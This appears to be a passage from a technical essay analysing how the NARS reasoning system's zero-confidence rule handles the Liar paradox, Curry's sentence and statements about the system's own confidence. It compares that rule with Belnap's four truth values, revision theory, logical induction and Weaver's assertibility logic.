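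If the Liar sentence L is "neither" in every situation, the pair is (0, 0), so the confidence is 0 and the strength is undefined, which matches Wang's view. If L is "both" in each of nine situations, the pair is (9, 9), so the strength is 0.5 and the confidence is 18/19 when k = 1. Eighteen coin tosses with nine heads also give (9, 9), although the averages before the last multiplication are (1, 1) for the Liar and (0.5, 0.5) for the coin. Goertzel notes that the four-valued form has an extra degree of freedom, which N represents. Strength and confidence leave it out, so they can't distinguish a sentence that is always contradictory from an event that happens half the time.

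Wang could represent a paradox as conflicting evidence instead of missing evidence, but the system would then treat the Liar like a coin that has been tossed many times with mixed results.

### "Inconsistent" for paradoxes, "unknown" for missing facts

*Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) offers a more direct alternative to zero confidence. Majkić gives robots Belnap's four truth values, which add "unknown" and "inconsistent" to true and false. Every basic fact is "unknown" by default and stays out of the robot's knowledge database until the robot learns it. "Inconsistent" lets the robot handle contradictory information, including paradoxes such as the Liar, while it makes deductions.

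As the robot learns, the values it assigns to sentences move up the information ranking. If it establishes that a sentence is true and later that it is false, combining the two values gives "inconsistent". This scheme distinguishes a proved contradiction from a claim about the number of beans in an uncounted jar, which would both otherwise get zero confidence.

Giving L the value "inconsistent" also limits what the robot can infer. Majkić gives "if A then B" the truest value whose conjunction with A's value is no truer than B's. In "if L then 1 = 0", the consequent is false, so the conjunction must be false too. The conjunction of "inconsistent" and "unknown" is false, but that of "inconsistent" and "true" is inconsistent, which is truer than false. The conditional therefore gets the value "unknown", and the robot is not entitled to infer 1 = 0 from L.

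One reply open to Wang is that L can keep the value "unknown". Negation leaves both "unknown" and "inconsistent" unchanged, so "L if and only if not L" is true in this logic with either value. The usual derivation starts from "L or not L", which is unknown when L is. The robot needs something more to reach "inconsistent", such as a user who asserts L, which is also how L acquires evidence in NARS.

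Another reply is that "inconsistent" covers too much. If one sensor reports that a door is open and another reports that it is shut, "the door is open" gets the same value as the Liar. The robot should look at the door again, but looking again does not help with L. NARS uses degrees instead, so nine reports that the door is open and one that it is shut give a frequency of 0.9, which further reports can change. But if the robot only adds information and never withdraws any, a sentence that becomes inconsistent stays inconsistent. This would be a handicap with sentences that are paradoxical by accident, such as "most of what I concluded today is false", because a corrected count can make them harmless again.

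Wang can also leave the distinction to the separate belief "L is paradoxical". This is more informative than a fourth truth value, because the belief can record why L is paradoxical and the system can revise it. But the distinction is also easier to lose, because NARS's inference rules use the truth values of their premises and would not take a separate belief about L into account unless the system had learnt to do so. The value "inconsistent" stays attached to L whenever the system uses L. Majkić has therefore identified a real gap in zero confidence, and Wang's reply fills it only if the system reliably forms, keeps and retrieves the extra belief.

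### Values that alternate

The proposals so far all give L a fixed value. The revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta, Hans Herzberger and Belnap developed in the 1980s and 1990s, instead treats the T-schema as a circular definition and applies it repeatedly. The procedure starts with any guess about which sentences are true, evaluates every sentence on that guess, and uses the results as the next guess. If the first guess is that no sentence is true, L comes out true, then false, and alternates forever.

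This lack of a stable value identifies a paradox. The truth-teller is stable in every sequence, but its value depends on the first guess. The value of the claim about the beans depends on what is in the jar, not on any guess about truth. A system that varied its guesses about truth and its assumptions about the jar separately could therefore tell all three apart. The method works less well on the circle of A, B and C, whose values loop forever unless the first guess is right.

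Each stage uses classical logic, so "L or not L" is true at every stage, even though the values of L and "not L" never settle. A system can therefore keep excluded middle, which Field has to reject. But "L is true" holds at one stage if L held at the stage before, so capture and release fail for L within a single stage. If a user asks whether L is true, the answer depends on whether the system has completed an odd or an even number of rounds.

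It is open to dispute whether the alternation is a property of L itself. The philosopher Patrick Grim found oscillating and even chaotic values for some collections of sentences, but Vezerides and Kehagias argue that such behaviour belongs to the procedure and not to the sentences. Their own procedure moves each degree only part of the way toward the value its sentence implies. With steps of one tenth, the Liar's value goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.76, and approaches 0.5. With full steps, the same formula gives the endless alternation of revision theory. A revision theorist could answer that full steps are not arbitrary, because the T-schema prescribes them when it serves as a definition.

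Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, use alternation to explain how a person can think about the Liar at all. A brain is in one state at a time, they argue, and being aware that L is true is a different state from being aware that it is false. Nobody could be in both at once. In their *Strange Loop Model*, one group of brain processes underlies conscious experience and another draws inferences from it. The conclusions feed back into experience and become the input for the next inference, so the brain takes up the incompatible values one after the other. (Cheimarios and Cheimariou take the opposite course in *Logical Consistency as a Dynamical Invariant* (2025), encoding the Liar as a superposition of both values in a four-qubit circuit.)

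People eventually get bored with the Liar, so the loop must end. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to outside interruptions and to the brain's *metastable* dynamics, in which no pattern of activity lasts for long. Their model is theoretical, and they did not measure brain activity in people reading the Liar. They also draw too strong a contrast with computers. A program that evaluates L without a limit will run forever, but a counter or a deadline can stop it. NARS has interruptions built in because it divides limited processing time among many tasks.

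The table compares the options. "Neither" and "both" are Belnap's values. The row for Majkić's scheme covers the case where the system has derived a contradiction from L.

| Option | Liar | Truth-teller | Number of beans is even | What the option can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero confidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | None of the three |
| Fuzzy truth | 0.5 | Any degree | Open until someone counts | The Liar from the other two, if the system keeps all solutions |
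| Field's degrees of belief | 0, and 0 for its negation | Not forced to 0, but may be 0 on both sides | Two degrees that sum to 1 | The Liar from the beans |
| Dempster–Shafer belief | 0 on both sides | 0 on both sides | 0 on both sides | None of the three |
| "Neither" for all unsettled sentences | Neither | Neither | Neither | None of the three |
| Priest's "both" | Both | Not fixed | True or false, but the value does not record ignorance | The Liar from the other two |
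| Majkić's "inconsistent" and "unknown" | Both | Neither | Neither | The Liar from the other two |
| Revision theory | Alternates | Keeps its starting value | Depends on the contents of the jar | All three, with enough separate runs |

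## Statements about the system's own confidence

A Liar sentence mentions only its own truth, which no sensor can detect. NARS can observe confidence, however, so it can collect evidence about a statement that mentions its own confidence. Wang's argument for zero confidence depends on there being no evidence about the statement.

### A statement that zero confidence makes true

Let R be the statement "this statement has confidence 0 in this system". R is a revenge sentence against Wang's zero-confidence rule. If the system follows the rule and gives R a confidence of 0, then R is true. A system that looks up its confidence in R will find that it is 0, and it then has evidence for R.

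The following calculations for R and a second statement, S, are illustrations based on Wang's formulas, not published results. They assume that k = 1 and that each self-check adds one new unit of evidence.

The first check finds a confidence of 0, so it adds a positive unit and the confidence rises to 0.5. R is now false. The second check adds a negative unit, and so does every later one, because the confidence never returns to 0. After n checks,

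$$f = \frac{1}{n} \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

R therefore settles as confidently false, which is correct, since its confidence is not 0. Unlike the Liar, R has a consistent state, and the system reaches it without help. Once the system has checked, it can't stay in the state that Wang's rule prescribes.

The first check needs a sensor that can report that there is no judgment about R, because NARS can't store a judgment with confidence 0. Without such a sensor, R could stay true indefinitely without the system detecting it. A user who asserted R at the default confidence would only delay the outcome. The assertion's nine units of positive evidence would make R false at once, and its frequency would fall to 0.5 after nine checks and to 0.1 after 81.

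A harder case combines R with the Liar: "this statement is false or has confidence 0 in this system". At zero confidence, the second half is true, so the whole statement is true. At any higher confidence, the second half is false, which leaves a Liar sentence. The only consistent state is one in which the statement is true and the system has no evidence for it. Zero confidence therefore avoids the paradox here only if the system ignores evidence that a single check would supply.

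### A statement whose verdict keeps changing

Let S be the statement "my expectation for this statement is below 0.5". Without evidence, the expectation e is exactly 0.5, so S is false on the first check, and the system adds one unit of negative evidence, which lowers e to 0.25. S is then true on the second check, so the system adds one unit of positive evidence, and e returns to 0.5. The verdict keeps alternating between false and true as the checks continue.

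| Checks | Latest verdict on R | f of R | Latest verdict on S | f of S | c of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Undefined | None | Undefined | 0 |
| 1 | True | 1 | False | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | False | 0.5 | True | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | False | 0.33 | False | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | False | 0.25 | True | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | False | 0.1 | True | 0.5 | 0.91 |

Each rise in the confidence in S comes from a new observation, so the system is not double counting. About half of all future checks will find S true, but ⟨0.5, 0.8⟩ is a poor answer to the question "Is S true now?" because S is either true or false at any given moment. The system could find out which by checking, but recording the result would change the answer. The 0.5 also differs from a fuzzy value of 0.5 because it is a share of verdicts rather than a degree of truth.

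Other thresholds give a similar result. The statement "my expectation for this statement is below 0.8" is true at the first two checks and false at the third. In the long run, it is true at four checks in five, and the expectation approaches 0.8.

Reversing the comparison gives the self-fulfilling statement "my expectation for this statement is above 0.5". With no prior evidence, the first check finds it false, which lowers the expectation, so every later check also finds it false. If a user first asserts it at the default confidence, the expectation starts at 0.95 and every check finds it true. The two systems end up with opposite beliefs, each well supported and correct. This is a version of the truth-teller in which the first piece of evidence determines the value.

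### Shared evidence and dated versions

These results assume that each check has its own evidential base, which is natural if a sensor report enters the system as a new input. If the system instead derived each reading from the judgment already in memory, the old and new verdicts would share an input, and the system could not pool them. For R, it would then hold two rival judgments with equal confidence, ⟨1, 0.5⟩ and ⟨0, 0.5⟩. If the choice rule favoured positive evidence, the system would go on believing that R has confidence 0 while giving R a confidence of 0.5. The confidence of R and S would stop growing but would not return to zero.

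The results also assume that "this statement" is the same statement at every check. A designer could instead attach a time, as in "this statement has confidence 0 at step 50". If a check at step 50 finds no evidence, that version stays true whatever happens later. Perlis used the same idea in his 1988 paper *Languages with Self-Reference II*, where he argued that the inconsistency results about knowledge and belief are easier to understand if we remember that an agent's beliefs change over time.

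Dating the statements does not remove the difficulty for a system that learns from experience. After finding the first dated version of R true, the system may conclude that such versions are generally true. It then has positive confidence in the next version before that version's date arrives, which makes that version false. The generalisation then goes through the same values as R in the table. Similarly, the first dated version of S is false, so the system expects the second to be false, and this expectation makes the second true.

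### What a believer cannot combine

In *Epistemic Paradox* (1984), the philosopher Tyler Burge discussed the sentence "I do not believe this," a human counterpart of S. Someone who doesn't believe the sentence can see that it is true, and so has a reason to believe it. Once she believes it, she can see that it is false, and so has a reason to stop believing it.

Montague and Thomason proved theorems about this kind of instability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is provably equivalent in arithmetic to "D is not known". *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (Ghari, 2014) gives a short version of Montague's argument that needs only two principles: whatever is known is true, and whatever is provable in the theory is known. If D were known, it would be true and therefore not known, so D is not known. This proves D, so by the second principle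 D is known, which is a contradiction.

Beliefs can be false, so a theorem about belief needs different principles. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, lists the four that Thomason used in 1980. Writing B⟨φ⟩ for "the system believes φ", they are:

- **Introspection:** B⟨φ⟩ → B⟨B⟨φ⟩⟩. If the system believes φ, it believes that it does.
- **Self-trust:** B⟨B⟨φ⟩ → φ⟩. For every φ, the system believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true.
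- **Logic:** B⟨φ⟩ whenever φ is logically valid.
- **Closure:** B⟨φ → ψ⟩ → (B⟨φ⟩ → B⟨ψ⟩). The system believes what follows from its beliefs.

A system that meets all four conditions and also believes some basic arithmetic must believe every sentence. Now let D be equivalent to "I do not believe D".

1. The system believes this equivalence, because it believes arithmetic.
2. By self-trust, it believes "if I believe D, then D".
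3. These two beliefs together imply "I do not believe D", so by closure it believes that.
4. This is equivalent to D, so it believes D.
5. By introspection, it believes "I believe D".
6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, and everything follows from a contradiction.

Ghari also gives a version that replaces self-trust with two other requirements: the system never believes both a sentence and its negation, and it believes whatever the theory proves. If the system believed D, it would also believe both "I do not believe D" and "I believe D", which violates the first requirement. So it does not believe D. But this proves D, so by the second requirement the system must believe D, which is a contradiction.

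NARS does not fully satisfy any of these principles:

| Principle | Why NARS does not satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Introspection | Its internal senses report only some of its beliefs |
| Self-trust | Every belief stays open to revision |
| Belief in all logical truths | It has no axioms and too little time to consider every sentence |
| Closure | It draws only some conclusions, and each deduction tends to lower the confidence |
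| Consistency | It can hold conflicting judgments about the same statement |

Limited time alone may not be enough to avoid the problem. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* asserts a result similar to Thomason's without requiring belief to be closed under deduction or otherwise ideal. Its published abstract reports technical mistakes in four lemmas and one theorem, so the result is a reason for caution but is not settled. If the mistakes can be fixed, NARS's protection comes from its lack of self-trust and its tolerance of conflict, not from its slow reasoning.

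Both have drawbacks. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) objects that a logic of belief that doesn't require consistency only describes how agents with contradictory beliefs think, not how to reason correctly. Wang can reply that NARS has another standard of correct reasoning, because it must weigh conflicting judgments by their evidence.

The same paper shows that even modest self-trust can lead a system to believe a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a system that believes "if I believe φ, then φ" also believes φ. When φ is a contradiction, the conditional amounts to "I never believe this contradiction". A system subject to the theorem that believes this about itself therefore also believes the contradiction. The paper looks for axioms from which Löb's theorem cannot be derived.

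Alexander limits self-trust in a different way. He divides a theory's axioms into those the knower fully trusts and those that are true but the knower may not know. The knower automatically knows only what follows from the first group. If "whatever I know is true" belongs to the second group, the other usual principles of knowledge are consistent with arithmetic. Everything a machine knows can then be true without the machine knowing that it is all true. Alexander concludes that a truthful machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness, but not both. He also cites Gödel's suggestion that a mathematician might come to know the soundness of mathematics through evidence from outside mathematics. NARS could hold a similar belief, such as "most of my beliefs about the weather turn out to be true", at a confidence below 1.

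Other authors have restricted different parts of the theory. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) keeps a single knowledge predicate for all sentences and uses a separate truth predicate to state that knowledge requires truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that apply the principles only to well-behaved sentences, and notes that it is hard to say exactly which sentences are pathological. R and S show why, since R resembles a paradox but settles, and S would resemble an ordinary sensor reading if it did not refer to itself.

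### Distrusting one's own beliefs

Complete self-distrust is unstable too. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga distinguish between learning that one's beliefs on a topic are unreliable, meaning they track the truth poorly, and learning that they are anti-reliable, meaning they tend to be wrong.

A person with coherent beliefs who knows what she believes can't think of herself as anti-reliable for long. If she gives a probability of 0.9 to "the station is to the north", she gives 0.1 to its being false, so she can't also think this belief is probably wrong. If she gets strong evidence that her sense of direction misleads her, she should become less sure where the station is, and then she no longer holds the confident belief.

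NARS could go through the same process by revision. Evidence that its beliefs about directions are usually false would count against each belief and lower its frequency. The doubt operation could also lower their confidence. In either case, the system would have learnt something about its own reliability, whereas the zero confidence that Wang gives to the Liar comes from having learnt nothing.

### Nearly exact knowledge of one's own probabilities

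A system that believes things to a degree can have much more accurate beliefs about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, announced a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The result is that a language can contain a function P for the probabilities the system gives to the language's sentences, including sentences about P, even though the language cannot contain its own truth predicate.

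The system still cannot always be certain of the exact value of each of its probabilities. Suppose it were, and let G be equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1, which is also a contradiction.

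Christiano and his co-authors solve this by allowing an arbitrarily small error. For all rational numbers a and b,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\langle\varphi\rangle) < b\big) = 1$$

The system is certain that the probability it assigns to a sentence lies in any open interval containing that probability, however narrow, but it may be uncertain of the exact value. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The system assigns this sentence a probability of 0.3. It is certain that this probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but it assigns a probability of about 30% to the value being very slightly below 0.3. This matches the probability it assigns to the sentence, so its beliefs are consistent.

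One author compares the restriction to programming, where it is unwise to test whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but does not show how to compute it. According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a system can satisfy a reflection principle of this kind when someone outside the system states it, but the system can't assign any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated in its own language.

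An imprecise sensor would have a similar effect in NARS. Suppose the sensor returns no result when the expectation is within 0.04 of the threshold. With the 0.8 version of S, the first two checks return "true" and raise the expectation to 0.83. The third returns no result, so the confidence stops at 0.67. With the original S, the expectation starts exactly at the threshold, so the sensor never returns a result and the confidence stays at 0. For S, the zero-confidence rule therefore fails only if the system can observe itself precisely enough.

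### Paradox resistance in logical induction

Logical induction is a theory of how to give probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat these probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and a probability of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist.

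For each day n and each rational threshold p between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below p on that day:

$$\chi_n^p \leftrightarrow \big(P_n(\chi_n^p) < p\big)$$

The paradox-resistance theorem states that the probability of these sentences converges to the threshold:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\chi_n^p) = p$$

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the result by imagining a friend who can read your beliefs from a precise brain scan. The friend asks how likely you think it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become very sure that you will, your probability is too high for the claim to be true, so you should lower it. If you become fairly sure that you won't, you should raise it. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scan will show a probability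 above or below it, and you expect the claim to turn out true about 80% of the time.

A trader who could react to the exact price would still make money by buying whenever the price was below p and selling otherwise. The definition therefore requires strategies to be continuous in the prices, so a trader can't switch from buying to selling at a single point. A logical inductor's trust in its own future beliefs has a similar limit. If it learns that tomorrow's probability for a sentence of this kind will be above p, it should conclude that the sentence is false rather than defer to tomorrow's probability.

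A logical inductor handles ordinary claims about itself well. If a pattern in its own probabilities is easy to compute, it learns to assign high probability to true descriptions of the pattern and low probability to false ones, with a shrinking error. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of the theory, also proves that the difference between the inductor's current probability for a claim and its own estimate of that probability approaches zero over time.

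The convergence to p closely resembles the behaviour of S. In the illustration for NARS, the expectation for S approaches the threshold of 0.5, and with a different threshold it approaches that value instead. After an odd number n of checks, the expectation is 1/(2(n + 1)) below 0.5, so the gap shrinks as n grows.

The case of p = 0.5 is weak evidence against zero confidence, because a NARS system with no evidence about S also has an expectation of 0.5. The case of p = 0.8 can distinguish a system that has learnt something from one that hasn't. A logical inductor and a NARS system that checks itself both give such sentences a probability near 0.8, while zero confidence would leave the expectation at 0.5.

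The agreement is also limited because the two systems reach these values differently. A logical inductor faces a new sentence each day and learns from the whole series, while NARS revises one belief about S unless its designer dates the versions. The theorem concerns the long run and gives no useful bound on how soon the probability gets close to p. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about, whereas NARS has to use resources efficiently and choose well what to think about. Logical induction therefore supports the value that NARS would eventually reach for S, but not the steps that lead there.

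Even a probability that has settled near the threshold may be a poor basis for a bet. If a NARS system offered to buy and sell bets on S at its exact expectation e, an opponent who could read e would always win. When e is 0.5 or more, S is false, and the opponent sells the system a bet that pays nothing. When e is below 0.5, S is true, and the opponent buys a bet from the system for less than half its payout. The system loses at least half the payout either way. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that arguments from betting losses may fail for such statements, because an agent should not use its degrees of belief as betting prices for them.

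### "This sentence is not assertible"

A statement may also be about what anyone would be justified in asserting, rather than a number the system can look up. Weaver (2025), in *A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, calls a sentence *assertible* if we can be rationally compelled to affirm it. Let Λ be the sentence "this sentence is not assertible".

Two obvious principles lead to a contradiction: whatever is assertible is true, and whatever we have proved is assertible. Let Λ be the sentence "Λ is not assertible." If Λ were assertible, it would be true, and therefore not assertible. So Λ is not assertible. But this proves Λ, so Λ is assertible. The argument does not use excluded middle.

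Weaver blames the principle that whatever is assertible is true, even though it looks self-evident. If we used it to reach new conclusions, we would be using our method of proof to justify itself. In his system, someone who has proved that a sentence A is assertible may infer A, but may not use the statement "if A is assertible, then A" while reasoning from a supposition. The system keeps the converse principle, that a meaningful sentence implies its own assertibility. It uses intuitionistic logic, in which refuting "not A" does not establish A.

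Weaver proves that the whole system is consistent. Within it, he derives two results about Λ:

- If Λ is assertible, then "0 = 1" is assertible.
- Λ is not not assertible, meaning that the claim that Λ is not assertible leads to a contradiction.

He calls the claim that Λ is assertible *anomalous*. The system can refute the claim's negation, but accepting the claim would make an absurdity assertible. He admits that this is "not a happy conclusion", although it is not a contradiction. The system also can't rule out that "0 = 1" is assertible, so it can't establish its own reliability. Thomason's theorem places the same limit on believers.

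Weaver treats the ordinary Liar similarly. If the Liar sentence were meaningless, it would not be true. Since that is what it states, it would be assertible, but only meaningful sentences are assertible. The system can therefore refute the claim that the Liar is meaningless, but if the Liar is meaningful, "0 = 1" is again assertible. Weaver avoids the contradiction by leaving undecided whether the sentence is meaningful.

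Like Wang, Weaver gives the Liar no verdict. But Weaver's system can prove what would follow from each verdict, whereas zero confidence by itself doesn't record those consequences. Weaver's answer would not work for R, because whether NARS has a judgment about R is a fact about its memory, and a system with the right sensor can't leave that fact undecided after checking its memory.

### Which statements the rule covers

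A statement can refer to itself and still be tested by observation. The zero-confidence rule applies when neither input nor the system's observation of itself could count for or against the statement. This includes the Liar and the truth-teller, unless testimony has already supplied evidence. The rule also applies to groups of sentences that are only about one another's truth or falsity. If such a group has only one consistent assignment of truth values, as the circle of A, B and C does, zero is only a starting value.

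The rule does not cover statements about the words in a sentence, the system's past conclusions or its current confidence. R and S are about its current confidence. The system starts with no evidence about either, but a precise enough self-check gives it some about each. Wang's claim about paradoxical statements should therefore be limited to those that mention only truth.

The designer has to decide whether the system should check mixed statements such as "this statement is false or has confidence 0 in this system". The rule holds until the system checks one. The first check gives the statement a positive unit of evidence and leaves only the Liar half open, so no later check can settle it.

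## Whether zero confidence keeps a statement from affecting behaviour

Wang infers from zero confidence that a paradoxical statement will contribute little to what the system does. This is mostly right when the system uses a Liar sentence L as a premise and has no evidence about L. But a statement can also influence a system as part of a larger statement, as a goal, as an event the system remembers, or as something it spends time on.

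### L as a premise

In the 2010 specification, Wang gives each inference rule its own truth function. For premises ⟨f₁, c₁⟩ and ⟨f₂, c₂⟩, the confidence of a deduced conclusion is

$$c = f_1 c_1 f_2 c_2$$

Abduction and induction are weaker, because they treat the premises as a single piece of evidence for the conclusion. The amount of evidence is

$$w_{\text{abduction}} = f_1 c_1 c_2 \qquad w_{\text{induction}} = f_2 c_1 c_2$$

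and the confidence is w/(w + k) as usual. With k = 1 it can't exceed 0.5.

All three formulas multiply the confidences of the two premises, so if either is zero, the conclusion's confidence is also zero. The same holds for the other syllogistic rules. Negation, conversion and contraposition, which take one premise, also give a conclusion with zero confidence when the premise has zero confidence. Revision is different because it adds evidence instead of multiplying confidences.

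The table shows what happens as the confidence in L falls. Every frequency is 1, and the second premise always has a confidence of 0.9.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | c when L has 0.9 | c when L has 0.1 | c when L has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | L; if L then p | p | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Abduction | L; if p then L | p | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Induction | L; p | If L then p | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0 |
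| Revision | L; L from another source | L | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the limit case, the system has no judgment about L, so the rules have no premise to work on and produce nothing new.

The arithmetic in the OpenNARS 2 source code matches the specification. Its "and" function multiplies its arguments, so it returns 0 if any argument is 0, and its conversion from confidence to evidence also turns 0 into 0.

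### From belief to action

NARS acts on a goal when a single number exceeds a threshold t. Wang calculates the number from two expectations: how desirable the goal is (d), and how plausible it is that the system can achieve it (p). The rule has the same form as the expectation formula:

$$p\,(d - 0.5) + 0.5 > t$$

He requires t to be greater than 0.5. The Prolog version of NARS on the SWI-Prolog website sets it at 0.51.

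Suppose the system wants a goal G, with a desire-value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and believes "if L, then opening the door leads to G" with the same value. It can open the door, so p is 0.95. To get a reason for opening the door, it must use L to deduce that opening the door leads to G, then combine this with its desire for G.

| Confidence in L | Confidence that opening the door leads to G | Confidence of the desire to open it | Decision value |
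|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.846 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.538 |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.508 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With no evidence about L, the decision value is exactly 0.5, and the door stays shut unless the system has another reason to open it. But if a user asserted L and the system later reduced its confidence in L to 0.1, the system would still open the door at a threshold of 0.51. To prevent this, its confidence would have to fall below about 0.026 at that threshold, or below 0.26 at a threshold of 0.6.

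The protection is weaker if L is itself the goal. A user could give the system the goal of making L true, with a desire-value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩. The system has no evidence that it can achieve L, but the rule uses the *expectation* of plausibility, which is 0.5 without evidence. The decision value is then 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.725, so the system would pursue a goal that nothing can satisfy.

This calculation follows Wang's explanation of the rule, in which desirability takes the place of frequency and plausibility the place of confidence. The rule as printed has the letters for desirability and plausibility the other way round, which would give 0.5 here and stop the pursuit. Wang's explanation is also the more sensible reading, because under the printed rule the system would pursue easy goals that it had no reason to want.

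A threshold also has no effect when the system only has to rank alternatives. For a question such as "which of these statements is true?", the choice rule picks the answer with the highest expectation. A judgment of ⟨1, 0.01⟩ has an expectation of 0.505, so the system would choose it over a well-tested answer at ⟨0.4, 0.9⟩, whose expectation is 0.41.

### How a contradiction could spread

In classical logic, "A" and "not A" together imply any statement B. This is called explosion, and its usual proof has two steps: "A" implies "A or B", and "A or B" together with "not A" implies B.

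NARS's ordinary syllogisms don't allow this, but the specification contains both steps among its other rules. One rule infers "S₁ or S₂" from S₁, and another infers S₂ from "S₁ or S₂" and "not S₁". Suppose that one user asserts L and another asserts "not L", both at the default confidence of 0.9. Their assertions are separate inputs, so the check for shared evidence does not intervene. The first assertion gives "L or p" a confidence of up to 0.9, and combining this with the second gives p up to 0.81. The same steps would give "not p" just as much. (These are upper limits because Wang discounts such rules by a *reliance factor* between 0 and 1.)

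A relevance condition prevents the system from deriving an arbitrary p. According to Wang and colleagues, NARS forms an "and" or "or" statement only when its parts are related in meaning, time or space. This condition excludes "L or 1 = 0", but perhaps not "L, or 'snow is white' is false", where both halves contain the term "false". In the 2010 specification, Wang leaves open when the system should form "or" statements at all.

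The relevance condition therefore limits how far a contradiction can spread, but it may not stop it entirely. Zero confidence does stop it in this case, because the first step multiplies the confidence of L into that of "L or p", so that is zero too. This doesn't help once users have supplied evidence about L. Ordinary disagreements could cause the same problem as paradoxes, for example if two users disagree about the weather.

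### Curry's sentence

A harder test is Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then A", where A can be any statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Curry's sentence, unlike the Liar, contains no explicit negation. NARS's special treatment of "not" and "false" therefore doesn't protect against it.

For the sentence to make the system act, A has to be more than a prediction. A belief that the door will open does not give NARS a desire to open it. So let B be "opening the door leads to G", where G is a goal the system already has, and let C be the sentence "if C, then B". The classical argument runs:

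1. Suppose C.
2. C states that if C then B, so if C then B.
3. From 1 and 2, B.
4. Dropping the supposition, if C then B.
5. This is what C states, so C.
6. From 4 and 5, B.

The argument needs no evidence for C. It uses only the definition of C and would work equally well for any other B.

NARS can't follow it as written, because the specification has no rule for supposing a statement and later dropping the supposition. The nearest substitute starts with the definition, entered as an ordinary judgment:

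$$C \Leftrightarrow (C \Rightarrow B)\quad \langle 1,\ 0.9\rangle$$

This yields "if C, then if C then B". A theorem in the specification turns "if S₁, then if S₂ then S₃" into "if S₁ and S₂, then S₃", so the result would be "if C and C, then B". Replacing "C and C" with C would complete step 4. But Wang defines "and" only for two *different* statements, so "C and C" is not a legitimate compound. Without step 4, the system has nothing to derive C from, so C and B both keep zero confidence.

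That is a thin defence, since a programmer might store the parts of an "and" statement as a set, in which "C and C" automatically becomes C. The system would then believe "if C then B" with a confidence of up to 0.9. The check for shared evidence would still block step 5, because it would use the definition a second time. But NARS counts each entry of a sentence as a separate input, so a user could get past the check by entering the definition three times:

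- The first entry gives "if C then B", at 0.9.
- The second, combined with that conditional, gives C, at 0.81.
- The third gives another copy of "if C then B", which combines with C to give B, at 0.73.

With the same desire for G as before, the decision value for opening the door would be about 0.81, even though nobody would have asserted C or B.

Even without this programming error, a user could raise B's confidence to 0.73 by entering the definition once and asserting C twice. The first assertion gives "if C then B", and the second supplies C, from which B follows. This is less worrying because the user could have given B a confidence of 0.9 by asserting it directly.

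### Larger statements that contain L

A cautious system should not lose a good belief because somebody has attached a paradox to it. The specification gives an "or" statement, such as "L or snow is white", the truth value

$$f = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

$$c = 1 - (1-f_1c_1)(1-f_2c_2) + (1-f_1)c_1(1-f_2)c_2$$

If L has c₁ = 0 and "snow is white" is ⟨1, 0.9⟩, then "L or snow is white" is also ⟨1, 0.9⟩. This matches the strong Kleene table for "or".

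The result is less satisfactory when the other half has mixed evidence. Suppose "the coin will land heads" is at ⟨0.5, 0.9⟩ and doubt has reduced a user's assertion of L to ⟨1, 0.01⟩. "L or the coin will land heads" then gets ⟨1, 0.46⟩ and an expectation of 0.73. If L is at ⟨0, 0.01⟩ instead, the expectation is 0.5. About a hundredth of a unit of evidence causes this difference of 0.23, because the formula for f uses the frequency of L regardless of how little evidence supports it. A system that had removed the judgment about L would not have this problem.

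The code may differ from the documentation. In the GitHub issue *NAL3 Truth Function Inconsistent with Docs*, the user automenta reports that OpenNARS 2 multiplies the two confidences for "and" instead of using the longer documented formula. With multiplication, a near-zero confidence in L leaves "L and the coin will land heads" with almost no confidence, which limits L's influence better. But "L and snow is green" also loses its confidence, although its second half makes it false. Multiplying the confidences in "or" statements would likewise remove confidence from "L or snow is white".

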